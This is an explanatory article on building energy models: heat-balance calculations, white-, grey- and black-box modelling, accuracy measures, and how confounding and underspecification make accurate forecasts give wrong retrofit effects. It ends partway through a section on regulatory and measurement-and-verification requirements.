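# Black-box building energy models: why engineers and regulators hesitate to rely on them, and what interpretability adds

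## What building energy models calculate and which decisions use them

A building energy model calculates a building's energy use or indoor temperature from its features, the weather and how people operate it. Architects use these models to compare window designs, engineers to size boilers and chillers, utilities to estimate how much energy an insulation programme saved, and governments to decide whether a new house meets the regulations. In *Combining Physics-based and Data-driven Modeling for Building Energy Systems*, von Krannichfeldt, Orehounig and Fink (2024) report that operating buildings accounted for about 30 per cent of global energy consumption and 26 per cent of carbon dioxide emissions over the last decade.

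For most of the subject's history, the calculations came from the physics of heat transfer. More recently, machine-learning models, which learn relationships from recorded data, have taken over some of this work, and they often forecast well. A person usually cannot follow how such a model gets from its inputs to its output, and many engineers and regulators hesitate to base a design, a retrofit, a control system or a rule on it. Researchers have responded with methods meant to make the models easier to understand or to keep them consistent with the laws of physics. For a small house, the physics calculations are simple enough to do by hand.

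### The heat balance of a house

Heat enters a house from the heating system, from the sun through the windows, and from people, lights and appliances. It leaves through the walls, roof, floor and windows, and with the air that escapes through gaps and vents. If more heat enters than leaves, the house warms up. As an equation:

C × dT_in/dt = Q_heating + Q_sun + Q_internal − H × (T_in − T_out)

T_in and T_out are the indoor and outdoor temperatures, and each Q is a flow of heat in watts. C is the heat the structure absorbs for each degree it warms. H is the heat loss coefficient, the rate at which the building loses heat per degree of difference between inside and outside, in watts per kelvin (W/K; a kelvin is the same size as a degree Celsius). When the indoor temperature is steady, the left-hand side is zero, and the heating system must replace whatever lost heat the sun and occupants do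 not.

The heat loss coefficient has a fabric part and an air part. For the fabric, an engineer multiplies the area A of each element by its U-value, the heat that passes through one square metre per degree of difference, and adds up the results. For the air, the engineer multiplies the volume V of the house by the number of air changes per hour n and by 0.33, which is roughly the energy in watt-hours that it takes to warm a cubic metre of air by one degree:

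H = Σ(U × A) + 0.33 × n × V

The Open University's free introductory course *Energy in buildings* teaches the formula in this form. The British government's method for rating homes, set out in BRE's *The Government's Standard Assessment Procedure for Energy Rating of Dwellings* (SAP, 2023), contains the same terms. Its worksheet lists the fabric loss, the ventilation loss and their total on separate numbered lines.

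Consider a house with the following dimensions.

| Part of the house | Size | U-value or air change rate | Contribution to H (W/K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walls | 120 m² | 0.5 W/m²K | 60 |
| Roof | 60 m² | 0.3 W/m²K | 18 |
| Windows | 20 m² | 2.0 W/m²K | 40 |
| Floor | 60 m² | 0.4 W/m²K | 24 |
| Air | 250 m³ | 0.7 per hour | 58 |
| Whole house | | | 200 |

The windows make up a thirteenth of the external surface but account for a fifth of the heat loss. When it is 20 °C inside and 5 °C outside, the house loses 200 W/°C × 15 °C = 3,000 W. If the sun, the occupants and their appliances supply 600 W, the heating must supply the other 2,400 W, and no heating is needed once the outdoor temperature rises above 17 °C. To size the heater, the Open University course uses a winter design temperature of −2 °C for London. At that temperature, 22 °C below the indoor temperature, this house would need about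 4.4 kW, plus an allowance for warming up after a few days empty.

Convention plays a part even here. Extra heat escapes through thermal bridges at junctions and around metal lintels. The course leaves these out of its teaching example, but an assessor who follows BRE's worksheet and has no details of the junctions must add 0.20 W/K for every square metre of external surface. For this house, that adds 52 W/K and raises the total by about a quarter.

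This sum is not enough for larger buildings. *Energy Estimating and Modeling Methods*, a handbook chapter from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, describes three stages that all the procedures share: calculating the heat that must be added to or removed from each space, then the energy that fans, ducts and pumps use to distribute it, then the fuel or electricity that boilers and chillers consume. An office may heat one side of a floor while cooling the other, and much of its heat comes from people and equipment, so outdoor temperature alone explains less of its energy consumption than it does in a house. Engineers therefore use simulation software. The U.S. Department of Energy's *About Building Energy Modeling* describes programs that repeat the physics calculations for every hour of a year, or for shorter steps. The department's program, EnergyPlus, is among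 the most widely used.

### White-box, grey-box and black-box models

A white-box model, such as an EnergyPlus simulation, is built from the equations of heat transfer and equipment. Modelling the example house this way requires its geometry, the make-up of every wall, the glazing, the airtightness, the boiler and its controls, the hours people spend at home, their thermostat settings and the local weather. A major advantage is that the house need not exist yet. *Data-driven Predictive Control for Unlocking Building Energy Flexibility* (2020) describes the need for complete physical knowledge of the building as often one of the biggest drawbacks of detailed simulation. In an old house, for example, nobody may know what is inside the walls.

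The labour to build a simulation model also costs money. LEEDuser, a guidance site for green-building certification, puts the cost at $10,000 to $30,000, depending on the project's complexity, and the trade magazine Building Design+Construction puts it at $30,000 to $200,000 for large buildings. Both figures probably predate the use of language models to write simulation files, which may lower the cost. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies of language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC), 32 of them on building energy modelling. In one study, four cooperating software agents cut the time to write an EnergyPlus model from four expert hours to nine minutes. The reviewers judged none of the 66 ready for industry to adopt. Writing a model faster also doesn't supply missing information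 about what is inside a building's walls.

Modellers can calibrate a simulation by adjusting uncertain inputs until the results match the utility bills. ASHRAE warns that many combinations of inputs can match the bills equally well. In the example house, raising the walls' U-value from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 12 W/K of heat loss, and lowering the air change rate from 0.7 to about 0.55 removes 12 W/K. The annual bill would be about the same, but a house with the changed values would need insulation more and draught-proofing less.

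A grey-box model is a simplified physical model with parameters fitted to measurements. The modeller starts from a heat-balance equation such as the one above, usually in the form of a network of thermal resistances and capacitances, and estimates H, C and perhaps a factor for sunshine from measurements of indoor temperature, heating output and weather. This doesn't require knowing any U-values. If the data are good, the estimate of H should be close to 200 W/K, although it will not show how much of the heat loss is through the walls and how much is through air exchange. *Physically Consistent Neural Networks for building thermal modeling* (2021) points out that grey-box models need less historical data than purely data-driven ones because the physics already fixes the form of the relationship. However, the method requires skill, and ASHRAE notes that determining the parameters often takes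 a deliberate experiment on the building. According to *Machine Learning for Smart and Energy-Efficient Buildings* (2022), some researchers extend "grey-box" to any mixture of physical equations and machine learning, but the narrower definition is more useful here.

A black-box model of the same house, such as a neural network or a large collection of decision trees, can learn from past meter readings, the weather and the time of day to forecast tomorrow's gas use. It needs no description of the house. Where smart meters are already installed, the extra cost is mostly for an analyst's time and some computing.

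Sources disagree about which models belong in this last category. ASHRAE places even a simple regression under "black-box", because it considers the coefficients to have little or no physical meaning. Machine-learning researchers draw the line by complexity. *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (2026), which follows the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, counts linear regression as interpretable and keeps "black-box" for functions that are proprietary or too complicated for any human to comprehend. The second usage is the better guide, as the example house shows. A standard regression for a gas-heated home has three parameters: a base level of use, a temperature below which heating starts, and a slope. For this house, heating should start at 17 °C. Each degree below that should add 200 W × 24 hours, or 4.8 kWh of heat a day, which a boiler with an efficiency of 90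 per cent would produce from about 5.3 kWh of gas. An engineer who found a slope of 5.3 in the regression could convert it back into a heat loss coefficient, whereas a neural network with ten thousand weights has no comparable number. ASHRAE itself grants that this kind of regression has a physical basis where heating use rises in proportion to the cold, as it generally does in homes.

Data-driven models date back to at least 1991, the year of the hourly neural-network systems cited in the ASHRAE chapter. They spread as more data became available. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable machine learning for building energy management*, point to the meters and sensors in modern buildings. They also note that a learning algorithm needs only historical records, whereas a physical model needs detailed information and heat-balance equations. Von Krannichfeldt and colleagues add that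 the short set-up time suits models of whole cities, where surveying every building would be impossible. Another argument for data-driven models is accuracy, because they learn from measurements of the building as constructed, whereas a simulation describes the building as drawn.

A model that depends on records can be used only after someone has built and metered the building, or enough similar ones. Sensor faults and short records degrade its results. *Can AI Make Energy Retrofit Decisions?* (2025) gives the example of a model that learned from buildings in a cold climate and may do poorly in a hot one, where the same retrofit has a different effect.

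### Design, retrofit, operation and public policy

Designers most often want to know which of two options will use less energy, such as two types of glazing, or a chiller and a more expensive alternative. ASHRAE considers simulation especially well suited to such comparisons, because the relative result is likely to be reasonably accurate even if the modeller has guessed the operating hours wrong. The same error goes into both simulations. Absolute predictions are harder, but some projects need them. The designer of a zero-energy building, for instance, has to size the solar panels to match the building's actual consumption. Because a building has no meter readings at the design stage, a black-box model can help only if it has learned from other buildings or from simulations.

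An owner planning a retrofit first asks how much energy a proposed measure would save. Suppose the owner of the example house adds insulation that halves the U-value of the walls to 0.25. The heat loss coefficient falls from 200 to 170 W/K, or by 15 per cent. On the 5 °C day, the heating load falls from 2,400 to 1,950 W, or by 19 per cent. The load falls by a larger percentage because the sun and the occupants contribute as much heat as before. After the work, someone may have to show how much energy it saved. Measurement and verification (M&V) does this by estimating what the building would have used without the project and subtracting the metered use. ASHRAE considers statistical regressions usually adequate for M&V when the measures are conventional, such as new lighting.

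The handbook's guidance on the first question is mixed. It lists the savings from a proposed retrofit among the questions that data-driven models answer better than simulation, but says on the same page that data-driven models are less flexible for evaluating alternatives. Both statements can be true if "data-driven" includes grey-box models, since an engineer can lower a grey-box model's fitted heat loss coefficient by 30 W/K and run the calculation again. A network trained only on temperatures, hours and meter readings has no parameter for wall insulation that the engineer could change.

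Operators make decisions over minutes to days. They want to know how much cooling the building will need this afternoon, or whether a chiller is drawing more power than it should in this weather. Chen and colleagues report satisfactory results from machine learning in load forecasting, and describe its use in detecting faults and estimating how many people are in a building. Conditions favour machine learning more in building operation than anywhere else, because sensors record continuously and the operator finds out within a day whether the forecast was right. Operators also ask about the effects of interventions, which are deliberate changes to the building or its operation, such as turning the heating on an hour later. Model predictive control, in which a controller runs a model forward to choose its next settings, requires this kind of prediction every few minutes. Neubauer and colleagues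 find that such controllers have performed strongly in tests, most of them simulated, but that few buildings use them routinely.

Policymakers and regulators use energy models to rate single buildings and to analyse large numbers of them. To rate a house, a regulator needs to know how much energy it would use under the same conditions as any other house. The BRE procedure therefore assumes a standard household with standard habits, so that the result describes the dwelling rather than the people in it. One output is the primary energy the house needs per square metre per year, which is used to show compliance with the Building Regulations. This is a form of energy use intensity (energy use divided by floor area). American energy codes often rely on comparing a simulation of the proposed building with a simulation of a version that just meets the minimum requirements.

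The energy use predicted by either procedure can differ from measured use, a difference known as the performance gap. Bath and North East Somerset Council's *SAP Conversion Tool Methodology* (2024) reports that energy modellers often see SAP as a compliance tool.

The U.S. Department of Energy (2022) describes simulations of prototypical buildings, which officials use to develop codes, guidelines and incentive programmes. Officials use them to estimate how a rule would affect thousands of buildings that do not yet comply with it. Here, too, the people affected had no say in the choice of model.

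### Measures of accuracy

Most papers evaluate a model by comparing its forecasts with measurements that were not used to train it. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors. The root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, so it gives large errors more weight. If a model's forecasts of a house's daily gas use are off by 2, 2, 2 and 6 kWh on four days, the MAE is 3 kWh and the RMSE is about 3.5 kWh. To compare buildings of different sizes, analysts often divide the RMSE by the average use.

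The coefficient of determination, R², expresses how much of the variation in the measurements the model reproduces:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared misses) ÷ (sum of squared deviations of the measurements from their mean)

A value of 1 means a perfect match, and a value of 0 means the model does no better than predicting the average every day. Even a simple model can score high. The example house needs nearly 60 kWh of heat on a 5 °C day and none in July, so a model that uses little more than outdoor temperature will reproduce most of the year's variation.

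An accuracy score also applies only to the data used to measure it. Neubauer and colleagues describe a fault-diagnosis language model whose accuracy on a standard benchmark rose from 29.5 per cent to nearly 100 per cent after additional training. The model also worked on air handling units it had not been trained on, but its developers had to retrain it for chillers and other classes of equipment.

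### Interpretability and the words around it

Writers on these models use "interpretable", "explainable" and "transparent" almost as synonyms. Chen and colleagues count this confused terminology among the main obstacles to progress in building energy management. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) describe the same habit among physicists in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*.

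A model is interpretable if a person can see from its structure how the inputs produce the output, as with the gas regression and its 5.3 kWh per degree. Interpretability depends as much on a model's size as on its type. *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* counts decision trees as interpretable only if they have a limited number of nodes, and it classes random forests, which average many trees, as not interpretable.

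Gambhir and colleagues define explainability as the further step of connecting what one has read in the model to what the field already knows. The slope of the gas regression is explainable in this sense because it corresponds to a heat loss coefficient and a boiler efficiency. A coefficient for the house's postcode would be just as easy to read but would not correspond to any property of the building. Building researchers mostly use "explainability" for accounts of an opaque model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training, which are more clearly called "post-hoc explanations". Von Krannichfeldt and colleagues, for example, assess explainability with Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides a prediction among the inputs. The distinction matters in practice because a post-hoc explanation may describe the model badly, while an interpretable model needs no separate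 explanation.

Code is transparent when outsiders can inspect it. The U.S. Department of Energy publishes EnergyPlus under an open-source licence and cites the resulting transparency and impartiality as a reason to use it for building codes and standards. An open program can still be hard to follow. Hardly anyone could trace a year of hourly simulation by hand, and a neural network remains unreadable even if its developers publish every weight. Conversely, a vendor may keep a short, simple formula secret, which makes it a black box under the proprietary part of Rudin's definition.

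A model's behaviour is physically consistent if a change in an input moves the output in the direction that physics requires, so that more heating never lowers the predicted room temperature and colder weather never raises it. *Physically Consistent Neural Networks for building thermal modeling* concerns networks with this property, which can still be as hard to read as any other neural network. A readable regression can also be physically inconsistent, for example if a coefficient makes predicted gas use rise with thicker insulation, but a reader would at least notice the wrong sign.

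### The case against opaque models

Proponents of interpretable models argue that training data are nearly always incomplete, so an installed black-box model will meet conditions it was not trained on. Because the model contains no physics, nothing guarantees a sensible answer in those conditions, and because it gives no reasons, the engineer can neither check a surprising output nor correct it. Chen and colleagues make this argument and trace the building industry's scepticism about machine learning to the mismatch between training and use. They add that readable alternatives, such as linear regression, predict too poorly to replace black-box models, so they look to new techniques instead. Neubauer and colleagues add that operators cannot interpret or override a black-box controller, and that an owner who cannot audit a system will struggle to satisfy liability requirements. *Interpretable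 Data-Driven Methods for Building Energy Modelling* (Manfren, 2024) also lists interpretability among the challenges to deployment. The argument is plausible, but it combines four claims that need separate evidence: that opaque models fail in new conditions more often than readable ones, that readable models are less accurate, that an explanation helps an engineer catch failures, and that opacity is what keeps these models out of buildings. The last claim is open to doubt because Neubauer and colleagues also blame inconsistent sensor names and missing documentation, which would hold back a readable model just as much.

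## Why an accurate forecast can give the wrong answer about a change

Critics of black-box models point to failures in new conditions. Engineers often create these conditions deliberately, by replacing a chiller or insulating a wall, and need to know beforehand how the change will affect energy use. A model, whether black-box or readable, can forecast the energy use of existing buildings very well and still be wrong about that effect, sometimes even about whether energy use will rise or fall.

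### Comparing buildings and changing a building

A chiller's coefficient of performance (COP) is the amount of cooling it delivers per unit of electricity. For the same cooling, a chiller with a COP of 6 uses half as much electricity as one with a COP of 3. Suppose half the buildings in a city are busy and need 200 kWh of cooling per square metre a year, while the other half are quiet and need 50. The owners of busy buildings have more to gain from an efficient chiller, so 80 per cent of them have one, compared with 20 per cent of owners of quiet buildings.

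| Electricity for cooling (kWh/m² a year) | Efficient chiller (COP 6) | Inefficient chiller (COP 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Busy building | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| Quiet building | 8.3 | 16.7 |
| Average of all buildings with this chiller | 28.3 | 26.7 |

An efficient chiller halves electricity use in every building, but buildings with efficient chillers use more on average because 80% of them are busy, compared with 20% of buildings with inefficient chillers. Average use is 28.3 with efficient chillers (0.8 × 33.3 + 0.2 × 8.3) and 26.7 with inefficient ones (0.2 × 66.7 + 0.8 × 16.7).

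If a model's only input is the type of chiller, these two averages are the best forecasts it can make, so it should predict 28.3 kWh/m² for a building with an efficient chiller. But an analyst who switches the input from COP 3 to COP 6 would be wrong to take the 1.7 kWh/m² rise in the forecast as the effect of buying a new chiller. Replacing all the inefficient chillers with efficient ones would cut average use in those buildings from 26.7 to 13.3 kWh/m².

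Cooling demand is a confounder because it affects both the choice of chiller and the electricity bill. Adding it to the model's inputs would solve the problem, since the comparison within each row of the table is correct. Real records more often contain a rough substitute, such as the building's registered use. If the register puts one building in ten in the wrong category, the model will estimate that an efficient chiller saves 36 per cent in buildings registered as busy and 11 per cent in those registered as quiet. Both figures now have the right sign but are well below the true saving of 50 per cent.

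Statisticians write Y(1) for a building's energy use with a measure and Y(0) for its use without it, and define the effect as Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both for the same building over the same period. Records instead show the average Y among buildings that have the measure minus the average among those that don't. In the example, that difference is +1.7 kWh/m², while the true effect, averaged over all the buildings, is 20.8 − 41.7 = −20.8 kWh/m².

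Home retrofits raise the same difficulty. Zalipski, Zapata Gonzalez and Müller (2026), in *Predicting Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Of Building Energy Saving Retrofits*, give the example of houses in cold regions, which use more energy with or without a retrofit and whose owners may be more likely to retrofit them. A model without good climate data would then understate the savings. They also cite surveys in which retrofits are generally more common among higher-income households and, in most of the studies, in older buildings. If people who insulate their homes also tend to keep the thermostat low, a model will overstate the savings from insulation by including savings that come from their habits.

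### The ComStock study

The chiller pattern appears in *Data-Driven Decision Support for Building Retrofit Planning*, a study from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory by Jain, Nambiar and colleagues (2026). They wanted a quick way to screen large portfolios for promising retrofits before anyone pays for an energy audit. Their data came from ComStock, a U.S. Department of Energy dataset of 149,272 simulated commercial buildings, each of which represents a number of real ones. They trained three versions of gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, on 80 per cent of the buildings to predict energy use intensity (EUI). The three models reached R² values of 0.92 to 0.93 on the 10 per cent of buildings kept aside for the final test.

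Jain and colleagues then used SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, to see how each input affected the predictions. In most building types, a higher cooling COP went with a higher predicted EUI. They suggest this is because owners install high-performance equipment mainly in complex buildings with heavy cooling needs. They caution that the pattern is a correlation and does not mean that efficiency raises consumption. Their published list of inputs covers lighting, walls, windows, roofs, and heating and cooling equipment, but not climate, building type or opening hours. The model could therefore account for these only through substitutes such as cooling plant capacity.

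They report what-if runs for LED lighting and new windows, but not for chillers, where the learned pattern would have been most likely to mislead. In each run they changed one input, held the others constant, and took the difference between the predictions before and after the change as the saving. ComStock also includes EnergyPlus simulations of the same upgrades, so they could compare the model's predicted savings with physics-based ones.

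For lighting, the model's predictions were fairly close to the simulations. For small hotels it predicted an average saving of 8.2 per cent, against 6.9 per cent in the simulations, and for stand-alone shops both methods gave just under 5 per cent. The model overestimated savings in hospitals, offices and primary schools by 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points. As one would expect, it predicted larger savings where the existing lamps were older, up to 18 per cent for small hotels with first-generation lighting.

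The window results were worse. The model's estimated savings were two to three times the simulated savings for grocery shops and hospitals, and too low for large hotels, secondary schools and warehouses. For small hotels, the model's figure in the comparison with ComStock was about twice the simulated one. However, the model's window savings in that comparison differ from those the paper first presents.

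| Average saving from new windows | Model, as first presented | Model, in the comparison | ComStock simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small hotels | 3.59% | about 5.2% | about 2.6% |
| Small offices | 2.49% | about 4.0% | about 2.9% |
| Stand-alone shops | 2% | about 3.6% | about 3.6% |

Jain and colleagues don't explain the difference, and no single factor converts one column into the other. The difference affects the conclusions, because on the first set of figures the overestimate for small hotels shrinks from 100 per cent to about 40 per cent, small offices change from an overestimate to an underestimate, and the close agreement for shops disappears.

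Jain and colleagues attribute the weaker window results to physics that the model captures only indirectly. New glazing changes both the heat lost in winter and the sunlight admitted in summer, and the outcome depends on the climate and the controls. Changing one input at a time may add to the error. One of the heating inputs is the load on the building's hot-water loop. If that loop supplies the radiators, better windows would reduce the load, but the what-if run holds it constant.

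The reference values are simulated, so the comparison measures how closely the model matches EnergyPlus, not how much energy real hotels would save. Karpman and Rosenberg, writing about energy modelling practice, cite a large incentive programme in which projected savings came within 25 per cent of measured savings for only 39 per cent of projects. Data from real buildings would probably contain more confounding than ComStock, since owners choose their equipment for reasons that no dataset records.

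The study presents the model as a screening tool, and the results mostly support that use. The model ranked building types from most to least promising in broadly the right order, which is enough to decide where to send auditors first. But an owner working out the payback on new windows needs to know the size of the saving. If the true saving is half the predicted one, the payback period doubles.

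### Why the accuracy score misses the error

A model with an R² of 0.93 can still make mistakes of this size, because the score measures how well the model reproduces all the differences between buildings, and a single retrofit measure may account for very few of them.

In *Using causal inference to avoid fallouts in data-driven parametric analysis*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2023) simulated 918 versions of an office building with three insulation standards and three heating systems, and trained four kinds of model to predict heating EUI. They then used each model to predict how better insulation would affect heating use in a real building in Regensburg, Germany. With all the inputs, the models predicted lower heating use at higher standards. They then kept only the insulation standard, the heating system and the inputs that architects typically consider, such as floor area, volume and window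 sizes. The neural network's R² fell only slightly, from 0.96 to 0.94, but it now predicted that heating use in the Regensburg building would rise with better insulation.

Chen, Sun and colleagues trace the reversal to one missing input, the share of floor area taken up by walls and columns. Thicker insulation increases this share and a larger building reduces it, so it links the insulation standard to the building's size. When they restored the input, the network's R² returned to 0.96 and the predictions again fell with better insulation. Few architects would have thought to keep that input, and the drop in R² gave them little reason to look for it.

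The drop was so small because differences between the three standards account for only about 1 per cent of the total variance in their data. Average heating use under the standards was 90.8, 85.1 and 78.0 kWh/m², whereas individual buildings ranged from 14.6 to 327.1. A model that made no use of insulation could therefore have an R² only about 0.01 lower. The three averages were in the right order, so in this case a simple comparison of groups would have given a better answer about insulation than the neural network.

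A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is cold, so operating records show heating alongside low temperatures. *ThermoForce* (Wang, 2026) points out that a straightforward fit to such records can make the heating appear to have almost no effect. Wang tested several models on pairs of EnergyPlus runs with the same weather and occupants but different thermostat settings, so any difference in room temperature was caused by the setting.

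One of the models was a grey-box model fitted to ordinary operating records. In the heating tests, set in Chicago, it had the lowest forecasting error of any method, 0.76 °C. Its error in predicting the effect of a change was 1.36 °C, nearly twice that of a model Wang designed for that purpose, although it predicted the direction correctly 93 per cent of the time. In the cooling tests, set in Phoenix, it had the highest forecasting error and predicted the direction correctly only 1 per cent of the time. The paper's abstract combines these results, as if the model had been the best forecaster and wrong about direction in the same test.

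The grey-box model's fit probably gave cooling an effect close to zero, as one would expect from the thermostat problem. Its effect error in Phoenix, 0.64 °C, was identical to that of a forecasting model with no control input, which by construction predicts no effect. Wang concludes instead that the grey-box model predicted warmer rooms under cooling. Under either reading, a model with a handful of physical parameters failed here, so legibility alone does not prevent this kind of error. An engineer who looked at the fitted cooling parameter would at least have had a chance of noticing the problem.

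Measured data show a milder version of this problem. *Correlation vs. causal graph-based analysis of heat pump control* (2026) uses 14 days of records from one room. In a plain regression, each 1 °C rise in the temperature of the air returning to the heat pump was associated with supply air 2.1 °C cooler. Adjusting for other influences raised that figure to 3.6 °C. Nobody ran an experiment to check which figure was right, but controllers tuned to each would behave quite differently.

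### Combinations missing from the data

Even if every confounder is recorded, the data may not contain the cases an engineer wants to compare. Suppose all the busy buildings in the chiller example had efficient chillers. The records would then include no busy building with a COP of 3, so even a model with perfect information about cooling demand would have to extrapolate to estimate the 66.7 in the table.

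Normal operation leaves many such gaps. Records from a well-controlled house show full heating on cold mornings and no heating on mild afternoons, but hardly ever full heating in a warm room. In *BuilDyn*, Koch, Krug and colleagues (2026) simulated a building for a year and counted the combinations of indoor temperature and heating power that occurred. Two standard thermostat controllers kept the building within a narrow range, while deliberately varying the heating regardless of need covered a much wider one.

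They then trained the same type of neural network on each kind of data and tested it on a winter night, from a range of starting temperatures and at heating levels from off to full power. The network trained on normal operation predicted the right direction of temperature change over the next 15 minutes in 76 per cent of cases, and the one trained on varied heating did so in 96 per cent. In unfamiliar states, the networks trained without varied heating tended to predict temperatures typical of their training records. Data from more buildings did not make up for the lack of varied heating. A general-purpose network trained on many normally controlled buildings scored 54 per cent, little better than chance. Varied data would be hard to collect in a real building, because the occupants would object to a year of random heating. Koch and colleagues tested a single simulated building and say that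 broader evaluations are needed.

Checking that each input lies within its training range will not reveal a missing combination, because full heating and a warm room may each be common in the training data but never occur together. Some models estimate their own uncertainty, but this helps only if the gap in the data involves one of their inputs. *Modelling the error structure in Urban Building Energy Models* (2025) describes a model whose estimated uncertainty grows where data are sparse. The researchers left energy-efficient buildings out of the training data and then predicted those buildings' consumption. The model had no input for efficiency, so its uncertainty estimate could not account for this extrapolation.

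What-if runs that change one feature at a time may also produce a building that is statistically possible but operationally unrealistic, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge.

### Models that fit equally well and disagree

A training procedure can sometimes return many different models that score about equally well on held-out data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call such a procedure underspecified in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the training, then determine which model the engineer gets.

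A simple epidemic model illustrates this. The number of infected people at first grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long people stay infectious. Early case counts can be used to estimate this growth rate, but not β and D separately. A β of 0.3 per day with a D of 10 days gives growth of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 1.2 per day with a D of 1 day. About 30 per cent of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, and about 1.5 per cent in the second.

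The example house from the previous section has the same ambiguity on a smaller scale, since its gas bill could be the same with more air leakage and better-insulated walls. Halving the walls' U-value saves 30 W/K if it starts at 0.5 and 36 W/K if it starts at 0.6. White-box models can therefore have this problem too. Neymark, in a paper on testing calibration methods, notes that current American standards specify how closely a simulation must fit the bills and assume that a method meeting those criteria is acceptable.

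In *Quantitative framework for causality evaluation in data-driven model*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) built two models of a large industrial building's cooling tower, which gives off waste heat to the outside air. Both predicted the temperature of the outgoing water with a mean absolute error of 0.7 °C and an R² of 0.96. The researchers then varied the inputs and checked how often each model's output moved in the same direction as that of a physics-based model, with a score of 1 meaning always. One model, an ordinary neural network, scored between 0.03 and 1.00 depending on the input. The other, a network built by transfer learning, which reuses what a model has learned from other data, scored between 0.87 and 1.00. Accuracy alone would have given an operator no basis for choosing between them, even though the ordinary network was nearly always wrong about the effect of at least one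 input.

Statisticians have long known of the problem. *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) recounts an experiment that Leo Breiman described in 2001. Breiman retrained a neural network 100 times from different random starting points and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error, each giving a different picture of the data. According to *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of later work, equally good models often differ in which inputs matter. A change to the inputs that produces the desired result in one model often fails in another.

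Retraining the same network several times can help an engineer distinguish underspecification from confounding. If the data don't determine the answer, the what-if results may vary from one training run to the next, even when the accuracy scores hardly change, whereas a confounder tends to produce the same wrong answer each time. Running the proposed retrofit through a dozen retrained models takes little computation, and if their predictions differ widely, the engineer has good reason to distrust all of them. Similar predictions are weaker evidence that the models are right, because a shared confounder would also make the predictions similar.

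### Tasks that need only a forecast

These problems matter much less when nobody intends to change anything. For a day-ahead load forecast, a utility or building operator needs to know how much energy the building will use tomorrow under its usual controls. A correlation that still holds tomorrow is useful for this, even if it isn't causal. In the chiller example, 28.3 kWh/m² was the right forecast.

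Grauer and Ploennigs (2026) note in *Causality-Informed Time-Series Foundation Models for Building Performance Prediction* that models learn the correlations among temperature sensors more easily than the dependence of temperature on heating and cooling. The sensor in the next room may still predict this room's temperature an hour ahead very well, but the weakness hinders control, because a controller can act only through the heating and cooling equipment.

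Tests by Grauer and Ploennigs suggest that causal information adds little to a short forecast. They predicted the humidity in a student flat with Chronos, a model pre-trained on time series from many fields. Using only past humidity, Chronos had an error of 0.68 percentage points one hour ahead and 2.86 eight hours ahead. Adding past readings of physically relevant quantities, such as room temperature and whether the window was open, lowered the errors to 0.67 and 2.67. Outdoor temperature and dew point for the hours ahead helped far more, cutting the eight-hour error to 1.79. Neural networks with the physical connections between sensors built in did much worse, with errors of 5 to 13 points. No method predicted the flat's heating and cooling energy well, which Grauer and Ploennigs attribute to occupant behaviour that the sensors did not record.

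Measurement and verification is a less obvious case because it concerns the effect of a retrofit. The model only has to estimate how much energy the building would have used without the retrofit, since the meter records what it actually used. *The ASHRAE Great Energy Predictor III competition* (2020) describes a machine-learning contest built around this task, in which contestants forecast hourly use from past consumption and the weather. A model can do this accurately without representing how insulation affects energy use.

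Both uses depend on other conditions staying roughly as they were. *Causal Inference in Energy Demand Prediction* (2025) warns that correlations learned from confounded data can fail when the inputs shift or someone intervenes. A load forecast may go wrong the first day an operator cools the building overnight to avoid peak prices. If a tenant with more computers moves in after a retrofit, the baseline will not include the extra computers, and the electricity they use will look like a failure of the insulation.

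## What regulators and responsible engineers require of a model

A regulator who has to act on a model's output can ask for open equations that outsiders can inspect, results that a second analyst can reproduce, software that has passed a standard test, predictions close to the meter readings, or an explanation of why the model gives the answer it does. A model can meet some of these demands and fail others, since a vendor's secret formula may be very accurate and a fully published one may be wrong. Few rules governing building energy models require an explanation, although several come close.

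### Models as evidence in utility hearings

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates the state's privately owned gas and electricity companies, which often use computer models to support requests to raise rates or fund efficiency programmes. Section 1822 of the California Public Utilities Code gives the commission and the other parties to a proceeding access to any model behind testimony, and lets them verify it to the extent needed for cross-examination or rebuttal. The testimony must include "a listing of all the equations and assumptions built into the model". The section also requires safeguards for models that the utility does not own, so vendors need not make their code public.

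The commission's Rule 10.3, *Computer Model Documentation* in the California Code of Regulations, requires a party to provide, on request, the sources of the data, the complete input and output files, and documentation "sufficient for an experienced professional to understand the basic logical processes" that connect the inputs to the outputs. Parties must also keep an unmodified copy of the model until 90 days after the commission's last order. If a model retrains every night on new meter readings, the party would need to save a fixed version for the hearing.

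Together, the two texts require open equations and reproducible results. They set no accuracy threshold and name no software test, so both matters are left to argument at the hearing. The right of access helps because an opposing expert who can run a model can also change its inputs. A few such runs would have shown that the neural network for the Regensburg building predicted more heating with better insulation, without the expert having to inspect its weights.

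### How engineers calculate a saving

Rules on paying for energy savings concern the baseline used in measurement and verification (M&V). The main American guidance is ASHRAE's Guideline 14. The whole-building models that ASHRAE (2023) lists as recommended are all short regressions. One of them suits a gas-heated home:

E = C + B₁ × (B₂ − T)⁺

E is the daily energy use and T the outdoor temperature. The plus sign means the bracket counts as zero once T rises above B₂. This is the gas regression from the example house, with B₂ at 17 °C and B₁ at 5.3 kWh per degree. C covers gas not used for heating, say 8 kWh a day for hot water and cooking.

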